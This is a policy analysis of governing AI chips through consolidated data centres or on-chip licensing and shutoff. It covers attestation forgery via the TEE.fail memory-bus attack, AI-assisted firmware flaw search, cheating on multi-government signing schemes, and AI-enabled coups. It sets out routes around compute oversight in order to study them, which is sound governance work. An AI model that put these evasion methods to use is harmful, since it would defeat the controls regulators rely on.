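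Ansari's case for tamper-evident chips mainly concerns states, whose laboratories can eventually defeat any chip. For the first two tiers, tampering only has to cost more than complying. Tamper-evident chips are also easier to build than tamper-proof ones. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, CNAS, 2024) recommends starting with firmware updates, then making chips tamper-evident, and working toward tamper-proof ones in later generations. Scher and colleagues used this report for their timetable.

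However, evidence of tampering deters only attackers who fear discovery. The CNAS report therefore groups attackers by how much they mind being caught. Some would spend little and are very anxious to avoid detection, others would spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and the last group does not care. A tamper-evident seal works well against a government that wants to cheat while remaining in an agreement, but it does not slow one that has already expelled the inspectors. Against that government, all that matters is how long the lock takes to break and how many chips each success unlocks.

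Tamper evidence also brings back some of the inspections that on-chip control was supposed to replace. Checking the seals on 100,000 chips at 10,000 sites once a year would take about 27 site visits a day. CNAS accepts that tamper-evident chips suit cases where occasional physical inspections are possible.

### TEE.fail: false reports from genuine machines

Attestation could reduce the number of visits, but in October 2025 researchers showed that an owner could falsify it on some current equipment with a device costing less than $1,000. Their attack, TEE.fail, targets trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that should keep data secret even from the machine's owner. The researchers built the device from ordinary electronic parts to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including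 the attestation keys of fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). The outlet reported no known use of the attack outside the laboratory.

The stolen keys came from the servers' main processors, but they also undermined the attestation of the connected Nvidia AI chips. The researchers could run AI work without the protection that attestation was supposed to guarantee. An AI chip's attestation report is therefore only as trustworthy as the other machines that help produce or check it.

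AMD confirmed the result in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it plans no countermeasures, because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. This is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own servers against its customers, but under an AI agreement, the party with physical access is the one that inspectors are trying to check.

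TEE.fail would help the owner of a licensed chip lie about it, though it does not unlock the chip. For example, the owner could report that the chip had installed the latest firmware when it was still running a version with a known flaw. The regulator would see nothing unusual and keep sending licenses. The blocks Petrie described in 2025 would be less exposed to this, since they enforce the license without relying on any report from the owner's machine.

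### AI systems that search for flaws

Finding a flaw in firmware used to require scarce experts, but AI systems are making this work much cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the UK AI Security Institute's network test cost $168. If a search for firmware flaws cost the same, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, about the price of five or six H100s.

That test did not involve AI chips. Their firmware is smaller than a company network and has fewer ways in, and manufacturers keep much of it secret. But small security programs have also had flaws that a machine could find. Ansari cites a study in which an automated tool, without human guidance, rediscovered flaws that people had previously found and fixed only by hand in the protected areas of simple processors.

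Defenders can use the same tools and have some advantages over attackers. A chip maker has the full source code and circuit plans, which an outside attacker usually lacks, and can search every release for flaws before signing it. It can also get help from the AI companies, whose unreleased models may be stronger than any an attacker can rent. In 2024, CNAS suggested that the US government offer a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current AI chips. AI systems would now make such a search faster and cheaper.

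Attackers probably have the advantage with chips that are already in use. Better tools will keep finding flaws in old firmware, and the manufacturer can fix them only where owners install the update. An owner who stopped updating in 2026 could break into the chip with the tools available in 2028. Regular forced updates and chips that depend on as little unchangeable logic as possible would therefore become more valuable as AI systems improve. Petrie's blocks are small enough to examine very thoroughly before production, but any flaw that an AI system found afterwards would be permanent.

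### A forecast from 2024 and progress since

In a January 2024 report, CNAS estimated that leading companies could achieve adequate hardware security in as little as 18 months or as much as four years. Counted from the report's publication, those periods end in July 2025 and January 2028. Scher and colleagues cite the same report for a slightly longer range of two to five years.

Little of that work seems to have happened. In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware off-switches and secure on-chip meters as technically plausible but without a working prototype. The ratings are based on published work, so a company's secret project could be further along. Nvidia, the most important manufacturer, has opposed kill switches and moved ahead with location tracking instead.

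This is consistent with the forecast, which estimated how long companies would need once they made a serious effort. On that estimate, if they began in December 2026, they would have a secure design between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. If the new chips then took another four years to become widespread, on-chip control would cover enough of the world's AI computing between 2032 and 2034. Until then, companies would keep installing chips without it, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the growing stock of such chips will be harder to govern. They therefore consider methods that work on existing chips especially valuable, but those methods have the weakest protection against tampering.

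### Ukraine's inherited nuclear weapons, 1991–96

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, but Moscow held the codes and kept operational control. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and about 2,600 smaller battlefield weapons. Russia took back the battlefield weapons by May 1992, but the rest stayed in Ukraine for years.

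How long the locks would have held is uncertain. TIME reported that the Russians calculated at the time that Ukraine would need six months to a year to decipher the codes. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) gives 12 to 18 months for full operational control, citing unnamed Western analysts. Neither source explains the basis for its estimate, and Russia had a motive to give a short one because it wanted the weapons back. Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25* concludes that Ukraine lacked key parts of a nuclear weapons program but had the scientific and technical ability to develop them "in a relatively short time."

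Nobody found out, because Ukraine gave the weapons up. In mid-1993, many of the missile units on its territory, including some that guarded warheads, swore loyalty to Ukraine, which was reportedly trying to gain control of the command systems. But the United States and Russia pressed it to disarm. If Ukraine had kept the weapons, it would have lost foreign aid it badly needed, and Russia might have used force. In December 1994, Ukraine received security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum, and by 1996 all the warheads had gone to Russia.

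The locks gave the negotiators time, but by these estimates not enough on their own. If Ukrainian engineers had started in earnest in December 1991, they would have gained control by mid-1993 even on the longest estimate, a year and a half before the memorandum. Politics kept the weapons out of use for the remaining time. A lock on AI chips could likewise delay a government that physically held them, but other states would have to use the delay to change that government's mind or recover the chips.

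In some ways, chips are easier to protect than warheads. A few working warheads may be enough to deter an enemy, but a large training run needs thousands of chips, so a lock that engineers have to break one device at a time is a much greater obstacle for AI. A government can also take a warhead apart and put its nuclear material into a new weapon without the lock. Nobody can rebuild a chip this way, and in Petrie's 2025 design the lock runs through the circuits that do the computing.

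A warhead deteriorates without maintenance, and the Russians worried about the missiles in Ukraine after the Ukrainians stopped letting Russian engineers service them. A locked AI chip, by contrast, stays in good condition and may even become more useful, because training methods improve while it sits idle. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, a training run that would have taken 100,000 chips 58 days before an 18-month lock would take them 11 days after it.

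## Who gains power when either arrangement fails

Speed, visibility and reversibility describe how a coalition loses control of AI chips, but not who gains it. A breakout by a government that answers to a parliament could be as fast, visible and reversible as one by a general who has just arrested the parliament's members.

If consolidated compute is seized, whoever commands the people at the site gains power. That is usually the host government, but it could be a faction within it, such as an army unit or the minister whose police guard the site. The operator's managers could also take over, at least until the police arrived. Ordinary chips work equally well for all of them. If on-chip control fails, who gains power depends on whether the unlocking method spreads or one party keeps it secret.

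### Many owners, or one key-holder

If someone publishes a stolen license key or a firmware exploit, every owner of an affected chip can use that chip freely, but the gains would be very unequal. The owner of 16 H100s could run a leading open model without supervision but would need centuries to train one. Most of the freed computing power would go to the companies that own large data centers and the governments that can give those companies orders. They would compete with one another, so the likely result is a new race rather than rule by one of them.

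A state that kept its method secret could gain much more. Aarne and Petrie consider an agreement in which AI chips enforce shared rules and need regular updates signed by several governments. One of those governments secretly learns to run its own chips without the updates, then refuses to sign the next one, and everyone else's chips stop. If it had 20 percent of the chips under the agreement, it would now have all of those still working, without making or capturing any more. Its refusal might look like hard bargaining over the new rules, so the others could take weeks to understand what was happening.

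The other parties would then have to break the locks on their own chips, without the cheater's experience. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to major states. This is one reason they expect agreements that only verify compliance to be more stable.

A government could also hide a shutoff in chips it designs for others. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest having rival states design the security components together and justify each choice to one another, which would make a hidden flaw harder to insert.

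### Does consolidation invite authoritarian takeover?

People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out their orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could do enough of this work to remove that check. One of their main concerns is a small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems. Consolidation might make such access easier to get:

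1. AI systems will be able to do much of the work for which a would-be dictator now needs willing people.
2. The power to use them at scale depends on large numbers of chips.
3. Consolidation puts those chips in a few places whose addresses the government knows.
4. The head of government commands forces that can take those places.
5. Nobody else in the country has comparable computing power, because the agreement forbids large clusters elsewhere.
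6. A leader who takes the sites therefore gains an advantage that courts, voters and rival politicians may be unable to reverse.

The first premise looks more plausible as armed forces adopt AI. Aarne and Petrie note that if a country's military consists largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems in effect controls the country. They suggest hardware guarantees could help keep such a military under civilian command, but they consider this use speculative.

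The second premise is less certain. A coup succeeds or fails within days, which is too soon to train a frontier model, so the plotters would have to use existing ones. If they seized a site with 100,000 H100s, they could run 6,250 copies of a model that needs 16 chips and refuse service to everyone else. But some uses of AI in a coup need far fewer copies. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, argues that models with strong hacking skills shrink the group needed for a coup, because a few people could disrupt important digital infrastructure at the right moment instead of overpowering the state. The post predicts that other companies' models, and eventually open models, will have similar abilities. Plotters with such a model might not need to seize a data center.

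Consolidation mainly adds smaller clusters to the compute a government can already seize. Without consolidation, those clusters might have stayed with universities, companies or political opponents.

The last step, from concentrated power to permanent disempowerment, needs the most support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the first does not by itself establish the second, and that anyone predicting permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. At a seized data center, the engineers can refuse to work, and the grid operator can cut the power. These checks are strongest in the first days, before the leader has replaced the staff and perhaps automated some of their jobs.

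#### The reply from the draft's supporters

Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their agreement, including centralized computing, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, could serve an authoritarian government. But they argue that unrestricted development is far more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world, and others would have few ways to stop them from making their rule permanent. An agreement that prevents this gives societies time to decide who should control such a system.

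Scher and colleagues also argue that many of the necessary powers already exist. The US government conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities, controls sensitive exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Where an agreement expands a government's powers, they propose shared international control, narrowly defined authority and transparency. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop, so the research restrictions would affect a fairly small group.

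This is a good reply if the agreement works, because nobody then has a superintelligence to misuse. It is weaker if a leader breaks out of the agreement. In an unrestricted race, someone who seized one company's data centers would still face rival companies and countries with models about as good. Under the agreement, those rivals would have stopped advancing their models, so the first leader to break out might have no equal for months. That leader would start from older models, though, and if the restrictions on research had worked, training methods would not have improved much either.

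The proposed safeguards also differ in how well they protect against domestic abuses of power. Narrow authority stops the agreement's own officials from turning chip inspections into general surveillance, but it does not restrain a president with loyal police. Transparency is more useful in a coup, because foreign inspectors at the site could tell the world, and perhaps the country's own citizens, who had seized it. Shared control is weakest in the United States and China, since either can veto action against itself. Scher and colleagues would let other powerful states join the Executive Council, but want to keep it small so it can adapt the agreement quickly.

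### Does shutoff give chip-producing states too much leverage?

With on-chip control, the worry about concentrated power shifts from the host to the licensor, who can make chips stop working in other people's countries. Ansari calls this authority a single point of geopolitical leverage and considers the obstacle political rather than technical. The argument has five steps:

1. A few states, above all the United States, control the supply of advanced AI chips.
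2. If the chips need licenses, whoever issues the licenses can also stop chips that have already been sold.
3. Importing countries will come to depend on these chips for hospitals, banks and armed forces.
4. They cannot quickly replace the chips or buy equally good ones elsewhere.
5. The licensor can therefore threaten essential services in a dispute that has nothing to do with AI safety.

Ansari expects importing states to resist the controls, and notes that the nuclear analogy fails here because the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. Countries with little computing power of their own would also have little say in how others used the controls.

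The licensor's own citizens could suffer too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that officials could use hardware controls to monitor legitimate research, hold back commercial competitors or deny computing to political opponents. It cites a 2024 analysis by Vipra, who expects such uses to spread, as happened with other surveillance technology. The paper proposes open technical standards so that no single company or country owns the control mechanism.

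#### Nvidia's objections

NVIDIA, which would have to build the switches, opposes them. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that the company's chips run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centers. NVIDIA argues that a permanent shutoff in the hardware would create a single point of failure, help hackers, and destroy trust in American technology. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

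Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the NSA introduced in 1993. The government would have held copies of the keys so that it could listen in. Security researchers found serious flaws in the chip. Matt Blaze published the best-known one in 1994, which let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The flaw thus shifted power from the government to the device's owner, much as unlocking a license check would.

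Nvidia had commercial reasons to publish the statement, which came out in August 2025, soon after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). But its objection about single points of failure is sound for any design with one license key, because an attacker who deleted every copy of the key could disable all the chips.

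Some of the other objections apply less well to licensing. Nvidia mainly objects to switches that work without the owner's knowledge and consent, whereas a licensing scheme could be public and part of the sale. But a buyer with no other supplier has little choice but to consent. The parking-brake comparison also fits a remote switch better than offline licensing, under which nobody can stop a chip before its allowance ends, though six days' notice might not help a hospital much.

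#### The same power, seen from both sides

A shutoff that makes seizure unprofitable for a host country also gives a foreign licensor leverage over that country. Chip-producing states already have leverage because they can refuse to sell more chips, but licensing adds power over the chips a country has. Russian airlines kept flying leased Western jets for years because the owners could not ground them. Had the jets needed a weekly license, the owners could have grounded them within days, and every country with leased aircraft would have had reason to worry.

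Using that leverage too freely could also weaken the controls. Ansari describes a model of export controls in which overly strict rules push the rival country to develop its own technology faster. Importing states might likewise invest in chips that need no foreign license and would be outside the agreement's technical controls.

The more promising reply is that several governments could share the power, so no single one has to hold it. The rules for sharing it would then determine who could misuse it.

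### Consent, expiry and vetoes

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, controls the rules that chips enforce. During assembly, the manufacturer puts the approvers' public keys into each chip's guarantee processor. The processor accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them, so one government cannot change the rules to suit itself. Smaller states could act together as one approver.

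The drawback is that any approver can block a necessary change, so the one least worried about a new danger effectively decides how cautious the rules are. A state secretly exploiting a flaw could veto the update that would fix it.

Voting would avoid giving each country a veto, but it could let a majority target one country. If a change needed seven of ten votes, a state would need four votes to stop the others from slowing down the type of chip it used most. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes, which would amount to a veto.

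The rules come with the chip's regular firmware updates, so they expire too. The first versions might last only one month, in case they contained errors. A chip locks down when its rules expire, so every approver also has the power to lock chips down by withholding approval of new rules.

#### What happens in a deadlock

Suppose three approvers cannot agree on new rules before the old ones expire on March 31. The chips work normally until that day. Without a fallback, they then stop everywhere, including in hospitals and in countries that had no part in the dispute.

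Aarne and Petrie would avoid this by letting some of the approvers extend the current rules. The number of signatures required determines who can cause a shutdown.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can stop all the chips | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Any one approver | One can demand concessions from the other two |
| Two of three | Any two approvers | Two can make demands of the third |
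| Any one | Only all three together | One can secretly keep its own chips on old, looser rules |

An approver could cheat under the last rule by agreeing to stricter rules in public, secretly signing an extension of the old ones, and installing it in some of its own data centers. Those chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Other states could ask for attestations of the installed version, but the cheater could claim that any chips without attestations had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

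A baseline ruleset would make a deadlock less harmful. A chip with expired rules would fall back on a permanent set of permissions, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights, instead of locking down. Small clusters with slow network connections could run anything, and larger ones could run work that the authorities had already approved, such as answering questions with a model known to be safe. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept losing frontier research indefinitely. The loss would matter less under an agreement like Scher and colleagues' draft, which forbids large training runs anyway. However, a baseline ruleset would be very hard to build, so early versions of the hardware probably could not support one.

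Another protection is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. Designers could achieve this by making updates optional, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. No government could then add abusive requirements. But the coalition also could not lower its training limits if better methods made small training runs dangerous.

Some states might want the power to cause a deadlock. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto in which each bloc can disable much of the others' AI computing. A country that is falling behind could threaten to use its veto unless the leading countries slow down or share their technology. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less explosive version of the threat of sabotage in MAIM.

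One proposal for licenses is to accept a signature from any one of several major states, so that a chip stops only when all of them refuse. This protects importers from a single hostile government, but it also lets each of those states license its own violations, and thieves need only one government's key. Ansari rates control by several governments as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled who should sign and what happens when a signatory does not respond.

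### A president claims all the chips

Suppose a head of government with loyal security forces orders that only the presidential office may use the country's frontier computing. The result depends on who can authorize the chips.

| Arrangement | How the president gets exclusive use | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chips in declared data centers | Police take a short list of sites | Until someone forces the president to stop |
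| Licensed chips, with licenses from the president's own government | The licensing office refuses everyone else | Until someone forces the president to stop |
| Licensed chips, with licenses from any one of several governments, including this one | Police take the sites and the government signs its own licenses | Until someone forces the president to stop |
| Licensed chips, with licenses that several governments must all sign | Police take the sites, but the other governments refuse to sign | Until the current licenses expire, about six days with Petrie's sample license |

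Licensing by the national government may be the most convenient arrangement for this president. The licensing office could shut out universities, newspapers and opposition parties without sending police, and no foreign inspectors would be present to raise the alarm, as they might at a declared site. If owners refused to hand over their chips, the office's records would show the police where to look. Dispersal would protect only owners who had found a way to run their chips without licenses.

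National licensing works better against a mutiny. If a general seized a large data center while the elected government kept the licensing office, the chips would stop working within days, whereas the general could keep using ordinary chips. Licensing does not protect citizens from the government that controls it.

Requiring several governments to sign is the only arrangement in the table that limits the president without a confrontation at the site. Even then, a baseline ruleset that keeps a hospital's AI working during a deadlock would also let the seized data centers keep running approved models, which might be all that someone consolidating power at home needed.

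The foreign governments would also have to decide whether to renew the licenses. The president might claim that the order was a lawful response to a war or an epidemic, while the opposition called it a coup. Refusing to renew would shut down computing that ordinary citizens depend on, while renewing would help the president keep control of it. Either choice would give rival states a direct say in who governed the country, which is what importing states already fear about remote shutoff.
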